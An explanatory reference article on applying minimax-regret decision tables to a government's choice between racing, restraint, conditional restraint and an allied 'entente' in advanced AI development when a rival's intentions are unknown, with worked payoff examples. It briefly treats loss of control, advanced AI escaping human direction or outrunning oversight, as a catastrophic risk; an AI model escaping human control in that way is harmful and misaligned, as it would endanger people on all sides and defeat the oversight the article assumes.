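# Regret tables for choosing between AI racing, restraint and conditional strategies when a rival's intentions are unknown

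## What a regret table is and why it suits an unknown rival

A regret table is a tool from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. It helps a decision-maker choose between actions whose results depend on an unknown fact. For each possibility, the table shows how much worse each action would do than the best one available. Statisticians developed the idea around 1950, and economists and engineers now use it on problems such as climate policy and flood defence. Here, the decision-maker is a government choosing how fast to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the unknown fact is what a rival government intends.

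Any proposal to slow AI down has to deal with uncertainty about what rivals will do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe the usual obstacle: each developer may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. They write about firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government weighing an agreement to slow down can't be sure whether its rival would sign and keep its word, sign and cheat, or race regardless. A rival's progress is hard to observe, and its intentions are presumably harder to read. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, intelligence about the other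 side's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

Misjudging the rival costs something different in each case, mostly because of two dangers that pull in opposite directions.

Loss of control is an outcome in which advanced AI escapes human direction, with catastrophic harm to both sides. Racing is worrying because capabilities may advance faster than the work needed to keep them safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster becomes more likely the further the leading developer's AI exceeds a safety threshold, and it permanently ends both developers' profits, including the leader's.

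First-mover advantage is the benefit a state gains by reaching advanced AI before its rival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe a race driven by the expectation that this advantage will be overwhelming and lasting. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) One proposed mechanism, in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is that powerful AI may automate AI research, so that the first nation to have it keeps pulling further ahead. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first.

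A government that races against a rival who would have held back takes an avoidable risk of losing control. If it holds back while the rival races, it gives up the lead and may still suffer a loss of control, because the rival's project can also go wrong. If it trusts a rival who cheats, how much it loses depends on how soon it notices.

### From payoffs to regrets

A payoff table is a grid with one row for each action and one column for each possible state of the world. For AI strategy the rows are the government's strategies, the columns are the kinds of rival it may face, and each cell holds the value of the outcome to the choosing government. ("State" in the decision theorist's sense has nothing to do with countries.) Write u(a, s) for the value of action a in state s. The regret of a in s is then

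R(a, s) = (maximum over b of u(b, s)) − u(a, s)

where b runs over all the available actions, a included. Regret is never negative, and it is zero for whichever action is best in that state. Minimax regret is the rule of finding each action's largest regret across the states and choosing the action for which that number is smallest.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a man who is about to climb his ladder and wonders whether it might be defective. If he throws it away and buys a new one, he loses 1 point whether or not the old one was sound. If he uses it, he gains 1 point if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it is defective.

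| Payoffs | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 |
| Use the old ladder | −10 | 1 |

If the ladder is defective, the best payoff is −1, from buying. Using the old ladder therefore has a regret of −1 − (−10) = 9. If the ladder is sound, the best payoff is 1, and buying has a regret of 1 − (−1) = 2.

| Regrets | Ladder defective | Ladder sound | Largest regret |
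|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Use the old ladder | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The owner who follows minimax regret buys the new ladder, because at worst he has wasted 2 points, while the other mistake costs 9. The size of the injury decides this. At an injury of 3 the two largest regrets would be equal, and below 3 he would climb. (Savage also allows the chooser to randomise. Buying with probability 9/11 would bring the largest expected regret down to about 1.6. It is hard to picture a government settling its AI strategy by lot, so the comparison below is between unmixed actions.)

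Adding the same amount to every payoff in a column doesn't change the regrets. The regret of a in column s is the best payoff in that column minus the payoff of a, so adding k to both leaves the difference unchanged. Savage uses this in a puzzle about guessing coins, where the player pays a tax or collects a bonus that depends on which coins are on the table. The guess doesn't change the tax or bonus, so neither affects the regrets.

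A rival bent on racing is bad for a government whatever the government does, and it would be very hard to put a number on how bad. A regret table can be built without that number, using only the differences between the strategies' payoffs against that rival. But a point must be worth the same in every column, because doubling the payoffs in one column would double its regrets and could change the choice.

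### Striking out the dominated actions

Some actions can be ruled out before any regrets are computed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025, revised 2026) describes decision-making under uncertainty as a two-step procedure whose first step is to eliminate every dominated action. An action is (weakly) dominated if some other action does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one. If the ladder's owner had also considered buying the new ladder with express delivery he didn't need, at a cost of 2 in either state, buying it without express delivery would dominate that option. Eliminating a dominated action changes none of the other regrets, because it is never the only best choice in any state.

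Researchers largely agree on the first step but not on the second, which is to choose among the actions that remain. Dominitz and Manski say there is no single best way to choose, only reasonable ways, and they describe three. A decision-maker can assign probabilities to the states and maximise the expected payoff, apply the maximin rule by taking the action whose worst payoff is highest, or minimise the largest regret.

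If one action is at least as good as every other in every column, it has zero regret throughout and the second step is unnecessary. *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies*, a chapter of lecture notes on game theory, gives a short proof that minimax regret always permits such an action. The AI case would be this easy if either racing or restraint were the best reply to every kind of rival, but it is hard if the best reply changes from column to column.

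### Wald, Savage and Manski

The earlier worst-case rule comes from Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which proposed minimizing the maximum expected loss. Wald thought this reasonable when the statistician has no probabilities for the states or does not know them. Leonard Savage reviewed the book in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). He objected to the pessimism of looking only at the worst states and measured each action against the best one available in the same state. He claimed little originality for this. He later explained that in the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best action in every state yields exactly zero, so the two rules coincide. Savage used the term "loss" because he found the word "regret" to be "charged with emotion", but "regret" became the usual name.

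One addition to the ladder example shows how far the two rules can diverge. Suppose the manufacturer pays 20 points to every owner of a defective ladder, whether or not he has climbed it. The "defective" column becomes 19 for buying and 10 for using, and its regrets stay at 0 and 9. But the worst payoff from buying is now −1 and the worst from using the old ladder is 1, so the maximin chooser switches from buying to climbing the old ladder, even though the payment doesn't depend on his choice.

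Savage's own objection to the worst-case rule was that it ignores evidence. An owner who follows it will disregard a free test of the ladder, however strongly the test suggests that the ladder is sound. In a made-up example, the test is wrong one time in twenty, in either direction, and the owner does what it indicates. If the ladder is defective, his expected payoff is −1.45, which is below the −1 he can guarantee by buying, so the maximin chooser ignores the test. Following the test has a maximum regret of 0.45, against 2 for buying, so the minimax-regret chooser follows it. A government that might hold back for as long as inspectors find the rival holding back too is in much the same position, and it needs a rule that can give some weight to a fairly good inspection.

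Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, brought minimax regret into public policy. His lectures on choice without firm probabilities, in *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2023), range from tuberculosis diagnosis and COVID-19 drug trials to income tax and climate. The climate work is the closest to the problem of an unknown rival. Because climate models disagree, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, proposed minimax regret so that a planner could compare policies without first deciding how much weight to give each model's forecast. A planner whose advisers disagree about a foreign government faces a very similar difficulty. In *Regret-based global coastal adaptation decision-making under sea level uncertainty*, Estevez, Feke and colleagues (2026) compared a regret-based approach with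 plain cost minimisation and found that it led to 3 to 50 percent less flood damage at a comparable total cost of adaptation. Their result comes from a simulation, and a coast, unlike a rival, does not respond to what the planner does.

### An opponent whose type is unknown

Game theorists have studied opponents who do respond. They usually assign a probability to each type of opponent, which a government may be unable to do with any confidence. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) drops the probabilities. Each player knows only that the others' types lie within some set. A player's regret is then the loss from not having played the best reply to the opponent's actual type. Hyafil and Boutilier call minimax regret the criterion that seems most natural for players in this position. They go on to study equilibria,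 in which every player reasons this way at once. A regret table is simpler because only one side chooses and each kind of rival follows a fixed rule.

The rule is cautious in a different way from maximin. In one game from *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies*, a player has one action worth 100 or 0, depending on the opponent's move, and another worth 1 or 2. Maximin picks the second action because it guarantees at least 1. The regret rule picks the first, because its largest regret is 2, compared with 99 for the second. In another game in the chapter, however, maximin players end up better off.

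A bigger table shows how the choice of rule can decide the result. The university lecture *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) compares three dike heights under three amounts of sea-level rise, with net benefits in millions of dollars.

| Net benefit | Low rise | Medium rise | High rise | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dike | 9 | 2 | −6 | 14 | 5.3 |
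| Medium dike | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4.3 |
| High dike | −2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 4.0 |

Minimax regret selects the medium dike. It is the best choice only if the rise is medium, but it is never more than 7 short of the best. Equal weights on the three columns slightly favour the high dike.

Doss-Gollin cautions that a table without probabilities still depends on judgement, because somebody has to decide which scenarios to include. This applies with some force to rivals. Minimax regret considers every scenario in the table, however improbable, and ignores any that were left out. Dominitz and Manski use the term "incredible certitude" for strong belief without a credible foundation. An official who is sure on thin evidence that the rival will race is in effect using a table with only that scenario, and will choose whichever strategy does best in it.

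A regret table also suits a government because the choice falls to a group. Ministers and intelligence services will seldom agree on how likely the rival is to cheat, and in the 1951 article Savage recommended his rule particularly for groups, as a compromise that goes against any member's opinion as little as possible. He did not think the rule beyond criticism, and it has many critics because it ignores likelihood.

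A brief search in October 2026 found no published regret table for national AI strategy. The published work consists of strategy papers and formal models, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, from which such a table can be derived. Roussel (2026) argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

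## Choosing the strategies and the rival types

A strategy belongs in the table if officials could carry it out without knowing which rival they face. "Develop advanced AI at full speed whatever the rival does" qualifies, but "win the race" does not, because winning depends on the rival. Four such strategies cover most of what governments and commentators have proposed.

### Racing

Racing means developing advanced AI at full speed whatever the rival does. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He also feared that it could make totalitarian rule permanent, so he thought it mattered a great deal who developed it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes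 how he treated the danger of losing control of AI as a further reason to race. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it at the critical moment to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while a country with no lead doesn't have that time.

Official support followed late in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In September 2026 President Trump opposed calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

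In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, and argue that this premise makes racing self-defeating. Superintelligence could give such an advantage only if it came as a sudden leap, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and only if it could undermine a nuclear deterrent. But a rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. The racing state avoids this danger only if the rival doesn't grasp the stakes, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win, which implies a close race that either side could lose. In theory, a sudden leap also carries the highest risk of losing control of the AI. Even if the state won the race and kept control, whoever ran the system would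 have enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably undermine the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

The argument applies only to people who share its premise. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government that wants a general technological edge over its rival can seek one without racing to superintelligence. The threat of attack is probably the weakest of their three dangers. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

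Two of the three had already written a paper on the subject, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), and the 2026 article relies on it at several points. A race would leave less time and money for safety research, speed up the automation of warfare and encourage secrecy. Winning may also bring less advantage than expected, because spies could soon pass the leader's advances to the other side.

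### Unconditional restraint

Unconditional restraint means staying below a stated level of AI capability whatever the rival does. Few people defend it in this form. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, came close in November 2026 when she called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Her passage in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* sets no conditions on China's behavior.

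The best case for restraint is that a state's own project can go wrong. Stopping removes that danger at once, without waiting for another state to agree. The time gained may be valuable. Amodei (2026), who does not advocate this strategy, thinks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A state that holds back also gives its rival no new reason to hurry. It can even give its safety methods away, because no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues mention a Cold War precedent, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

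The objection is that a rival may simply use the time to overtake.

### Conditional restraint

Conditional restraint means holding back as long as the rival visibly holds back, and racing once it visibly doesn't. It has to be specified in more detail than the other strategies. To act on a promise to race "if China cheats," officials need to know what counts as holding back, what evidence would show that the rival has stopped, and how quickly they would then change course.

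Katzke and Futerman favour an agreement of this kind, with inspections to verify that each side is keeping to it. They expect inspection to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. They argue that verification has historically succeeded under those conditions. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about the long run, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, leaving inspectors much less to look for.

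Advocates favor a conditional strategy because a government gets mutual restraint if the rival is willing and loses only some time if it isn't. The amount of time lost depends on the inspectors.

### Entente

An entente is a coalition of allied states that builds a lead, uses part of that lead to work on safety, and offers the rival benefits for joining on the coalition's terms. Amodei set out the idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Democracies would secure their own supply of chips, limit their adversaries' access, and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They would share the benefits with countries that supported them, until even their adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than refusing it. The coalition doesn't have to trust anyone at first, because it is ahead if the rival turns out to be hostile and can offer benefits if the rival is willing to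 join.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asks the same democracies to slow down. Independent evaluators would work inside each AI company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as verification allows. Training would continue, and the United States would keep its lead. In 2024 the lead was mainly a source of military strength and bargaining power. Now part of it is used to allow more time for safety, and Kumari reports that Amodei thinks the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. The attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments resembles conditional restraint, but it comes after a period in which the coalition has stayed ahead.

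Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, had attacked the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion* as "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. He calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Supporters of an entente can answer, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead provides time for safety work. This is true only if the lead is long enough and the government is willing to use it for that work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is willing, since the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment. Amodei partly agrees with Tegmark in his second essay, warning that AI which helps to build its own successors could outrun human control, but he still favors seeking the lead.

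How an entente looks from outside also matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci, a policy adviser, objects that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who describe it as a grave danger. If he is right, the coalition's offer will be worth less than its proponents suppose.

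Some proposals fit none of the four rows. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" focuses on making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and on countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. A threat to sabotage the rival's projects could be a fifth strategy.

### Why mutual restraint is not a row

Most proposals for an agreement aim at mutual restraint, the outcome in which both sides hold back. A government can't choose this outcome alone, because it also depends on the rival's decision. It therefore belongs in the cells where a government that holds back meets a rival that does the same, and shouldn't have its own row. A row for mutual restraint would need a value against a rival that races whatever happens, which is an impossible combination. Someone filling in the table might enter the value of both sides holding back in every column, which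 would make mutual restraint look like an excellent strategy by assuming the rival's consent.

### Three rules for how the rival responds

A rival type is a fixed rule for how the rival responds to what the government does. Each of the three rules below follows from how the rival ranks the possible outcomes.

| Rival type | If the government holds back | If the government races | The rival's ranking, best first |
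|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Holds back | Races, reluctantly | Both hold back; only the rival races; both race; only the government races |
| Opportunistic | Cheats when it expects not to be caught | Races | Only the rival races; both hold back; both race; only the government races |
| Determined racer | Races | Races | Only the rival races; both race; both hold back; only the government races |

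The opportunist would like to race alone, but it prefers an honest agreement to an open race. A good chance of detection can therefore keep it honest if detection has consequences. The determined racer prefers the open race to the agreement, so inspectors can expose it but can't deter it. Its leaders may not be malevolent and may just think that loss of control is science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to think.

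The cooperative type comes from the theory of the security dilemma. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how steps one state takes to protect itself can leave others less safe, so two states that both want peace may arm against each other. The problem is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and neither side can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that it could help attackers design biological weapons or find an enemy's submarines, although the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues also note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

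Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) describes the trustworthy state, which contrasts with the opportunist. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy state can show that it has this preference through costly signals, which are steps that an exploitative state would lose too much by imitating. Reassurances that sacrifice little don't help much, because both kinds of state will offer them.

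Katzke and Futerman use the same distinction when they describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. States in a trust dilemma prefer mutual restraint to racing and race only if they believe that others will. This makes all of them the cooperative type, but Katzke and Futerman reach that result by assuming that states are rational and well informed about superintelligence. A government that underrates the danger, or believes it can hide a project, may be one of the other two types.

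### The twelve meetings

With four strategies and three rival types there are twelve meetings to describe.

Suppose first that the rival is cooperative. If the government races, the rival reluctantly joins in, and both risk losing control in a race that neither needed. If the government holds back unconditionally, the rival holds back as well. Conditional restraint has the same result, but it adds the expense of inspection and a small danger that inspectors will misread something innocent and start a race by mistake. Under an entente, the rival sees a coalition pulling ahead, can't tell whether the lead is for safety or for domination, and speeds up to protect itself. Once the coalition visibly slows down and makes its offer, the rival accepts. Both sides end up holding back, but only after some racing and on terms that the rival resents.

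An opportunist also races if the government races, since there is no agreement to exploit. Under unconditional restraint, it soon learns that nothing will happen if it is caught, and it takes the lead. Under conditional restraint, it has something to lose, so it keeps its word if inspections are good. If it thinks it can hide a project, it cheats and builds a head start until somebody notices, and the government then has to race from behind. If offered a place in an entente, it will probably be eager to sign for the benefits while continuing some of its work in secret. The coalition's lead then protects it against this cheating, unless the coalition has already used most of that lead on safety.

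Against a determined racer, racing produces the same two-sided contest as before, but here the government could not have avoided it. Unconditional restraint lets the rival race alone, so the government loses the lead and remains exposed to an accident in the rival's project. Under conditional restraint, the rival rejects the agreement or inspectors soon find it racing, and the government starts racing late by however long that took. The entente's offer also fails. The coalition at least begins ahead, with its allies' resources, but every month it spends on safety narrows its lead.

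In the racing row, all three rival types end up racing. A government that races will therefore never find out which type it faced, and it may take the rival's response as proof that it was right to race.

### What China and the United States look like to each other

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI throughout 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to open a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Their negotiating teams discussed AI again in September, in consultations that *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called candid and constructive. After a summit in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*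 (Berkowitz, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) The presidents also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

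Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

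By Kydd's account of signaling, an unwritten and unmonitored promise reveals little about a rival's type, because all three types could easily make it. The promise also concerns the use of AI in war, and would not oblige either country to slow its AI development. The incident channel is a little more informative, since a government that used it would be admitting a failure to its rival, but it provides no evidence until a government uses it.

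Seen from Washington, much of China's conduct fits the cooperative type. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is trying to do so. However, public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret project, and Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper.

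American officials also have grounds for the other readings. Bessent says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Jensen Huang resigned in November as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry has called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said before he left that it had no reason to believe that secrets had leaked. If the cyberattack and spying claims are true, they would fit an opportunist. The case for a determined racer is mostly military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. China has also ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that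 it may buy under licence, and is building its own chip industry instead. A determined racer would do that, but so would a cautious state whose supplier had imposed one restriction after another.

From Beijing, the United States looks determined to race. Trump has said he is reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, and he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement but said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Chinese commentators are suspicious even of American calls for restraint. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

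American behaviour is less consistent than the speeches. Rendall and colleagues argue that a government fully committed to racing would hardly have loosened its export controls and let Nvidia sell H200s to China. It has also agreed to the talks and the incident channel, which is consistent with a cooperative state. Yet on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Former American officials have recommended the safety talks partly because, in Chow's account, the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese analyst could reasonably take that for opportunism.

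The evidence is weakest for the claim that China is a determined racer towards superintelligence, but it is too weak overall to rule out any of the three types for either side. Much of it would look the same whether the two states were opportunists or cooperative states in a security dilemma. Governments also change, and their ministries and companies pursue different goals, so a type at best describes how a country would behave for some years.

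### Two ways to get the columns wrong

Many informal arguments about the race use columns labelled "the rival holds back" and "the rival races". These labels describe what the rival ends up doing, which depends partly on the government's own choice. This is like labelling the ladder owner's columns "injured" and "unhurt" instead of "defective" and "sound".

Those labels can make racing look best in both columns because they include a cell in which the government races and the rival still holds back, which none of the three types would do. Racing is better than falling behind if the rival races, and it seems better than restraint if the rival holds back, because the government takes the lead. But a cooperative rival that would have held back moves to the other column as soon as the government starts to race. The real comparison for that rival is between mutual restraint and a race on both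 sides. Defining types as response rules prevents the mistake, because a cooperative rival then stays in the cooperative column whatever the government does.

The other error is to leave out the opportunist, a rival that signs an agreement, hides a project and goes undetected for a while. When people who trust the rival debate people who fear it, they tend to produce a table with two columns, a cooperative rival and a determined racer. Conditional restraint does very well in such a table because it gets peace with the cooperative rival and loses only a little time against the racer, which races openly enough for inspectors to notice. Without a column for the opportunist, poor inspection looks almost as good as thorough inspection. The section "Which other assumptions change the choice" shows how this omission affects the figures.

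Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is open to this criticism, since all of its states are cooperative. They rightly ask for verification, because even two cooperative states may race if neither can see what the other is doing. But it is easier for inspectors to reassure an honest partner than to catch a clever cheat, and a government can't know in advance which its inspectors will have to do.

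## Filling in the payoffs and computing the regrets

Each of the twelve meetings now needs a number. The numbers below are illustrative and were invented for this reference, so a reader who disagrees with an entry can change it and redo the arithmetic by hand. They describe a government that starts slightly ahead of its rival, as the United States does in Amodei's essays. A table drawn up in Beijing would have lower values in the racing row.

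### The scale and the race-risk cost

The scale assigns 100 to a clean win, in which the government reaches advanced AI first and keeps it under control, and 0 to a clean win for the rival. An official can value any other outcome by asking what gamble between these two would be equally good. If she would be just as happy with mutual restraint as with a 60 percent chance of a clean win for her own country and a 40 percent chance of one for the rival, mutual restraint is worth 60. The racing entries are easier to read, since 65 roughly means that the government would win the race 65 times in 100 if nobody lost control.

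The two fixed points are the same in every column, so a point is worth the same in each, as a regret table requires. This is a simplification, because the table counts a cooperative rival's victory and a determined racer's victory both as 0, although the first would probably be easier to live with.

Loss of control scores far below 0 because it ruins the winner as well as the loser. Roussel uses a similar scale, on which a safe win is worth 1, and allows the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed 1 because human extinction would far outweigh any strategic gain. In this table, the harm is 400 points, four times the gap between winning the race and losing it.

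The race-risk cost, c, is the probability that a full two-sided race ends in loss of control, multiplied by the harm of that outcome in table points. With a 10 percent risk and a harm of 400 points, c is 40. Only the product enters the table, so a 1 percent risk of a 4,000-point harm gives the same payoffs. Two officials who disagree about both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be may still have the same c.

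A 10 percent risk is lower than some published estimates. Roussel assumes 15 percent for a state that races, citing surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. However, the surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about a race between two states. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions. He puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the United States and China adopt the slowdown he recommends.

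That second estimate matters because c should count only the risk that racing adds. A risk that remains whatever the government does has no effect on the regrets, like the tax in Savage's coin puzzle. If both of Kokotajlo's figures refer to the same kind of disaster, racing would add at least 35 percentage points of risk, and c would be at least 140. The section "How the choice changes with the risk of losing control" covers other values of c.

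### The twelve entries

Each entry is the value of the outcome if control holds, minus a share of c.

| Base payoffs | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 85 − c | 65 − c | 60 − c |
| Unconditional restraint | 60 | 10 − c/2 | 10 − c/2 |
| Conditional restraint | 55 | 55 | 45 − c |
| Entente | 75 − 3c/4 | 60 − 3c/4 | 55 − 3c/4 |

**Racing.** A cooperative rival joins the race late and reluctantly, so the government usually wins, and the entry is 85. An opportunist joins willingly and may already have a hidden project, so the entry is 65. A determined racer has committed its resources from the start, but the government began ahead and is still a slight favourite, so the entry is 60. All three cells include the full c, because a government that races always ends up in a two-sided race.

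**Unconditional restraint.** Against a cooperative rival, the result is mutual restraint, worth 60. Neither side wins, but the government keeps some of its lead and both sides gain time. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* says the appeal of such a deal is that each country can take the time it needs to become confident in its systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners. The post responds to Plan A, the slowdown proposed by Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Mutual restraint is worth much less than a clean win because it postpones the benefits of advanced AI and lets the rival catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt and concedes that it would give up the American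 lead. A government that cares mainly about staying ahead would enter a number below 60.

The other two types of rival race alone. The entry for each is 10, which allows for the chance that the rival's project stalls and for any benefits that reach the loser. The opportunist and the determined racer get the same entry because an opportunist with nothing to fear behaves like a determined racer. The share of c is set at one half because only one project can go wrong and no competitor is close enough to hurry it.

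If the government chooses conditional restraint and the rival is cooperative, it again gets the payoff for mutual restraint, less 5 points for verification. Money accounts for little of this deduction. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. More of the deduction is for the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists among the disadvantages of its own proposal, and the risk that a false alarm starts a race.

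The entry against an opportunist is also 55, on the assumption that inspections are good enough to make it comply. A determined racer breaks or rejects the agreement, so the government enters the same race as in the top row, but late. The late start takes away 15 points, including any spending on inspections, and lowers the chance of winning from 60 to 45 percent. The cell includes the full c because both sides are now racing.

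**Entente.** Against a cooperative rival, the coalition gets 75, 10 points less than racing. It loses 5 by spending part of its lead on safety and another 5 through the benefits it offers. A determined racer refuses the offer, so the coalition loses only the first 5 and gets 55. An opportunist accepts and collects some of the benefits, but it must hide its racing, which slows it down. The entry is 60, again 5 below racing, on the assumption that these two effects cancel. The share of c is three quarters in all three cells because the coalition is still racing, though with more safety work than a government that spends none of its lead.

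### The entries most open to dispute

The 55 for conditional restraint against an opportunist depends entirely on the inspectors. Kokotajlo argues that inspection could work because about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres, which governments could declare and monitor. He told 80,000 Hours that a secret project using the remainder could not keep pace for the first couple of years, though it might achieve a great deal over decades. But he is describing a system in which laboratories publish their research logs in real time. He expects less from government auditors who visit once a month, because a company could do a lot between visits and might pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research. The 55 assumes something close to the real-time system, and the United States and China have nothing like it.

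If the agreement lasts for years and then collapses, the race that follows may also be more dangerous than a race today. Both sides will have far more computing power by then, and Kokotajlo worries that they could rush through a year's progress in a month. He wants each side to be able to disable or destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. Without an arrangement like this, a late race should perhaps carry more than the full c. This probably matters little against a determined racer, which breaks the agreement early, but it would matter more against an opportunist that behaved well for five years and then cheated.

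The half share of c for a one-sided race is probably too low. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, assigns both countries the full cost if either one accelerates, though it lists this among the assumptions worth varying. In Roussel's model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was. By this reference's calculation from the model's equations, a one-sided race between two evenly matched states carries 68 to 82 percent of the risk of a two-sided race, depending on how uncertain the technology is. A higher share would lower the payoff of unconditional restraint, which already has the largest regret in the table.

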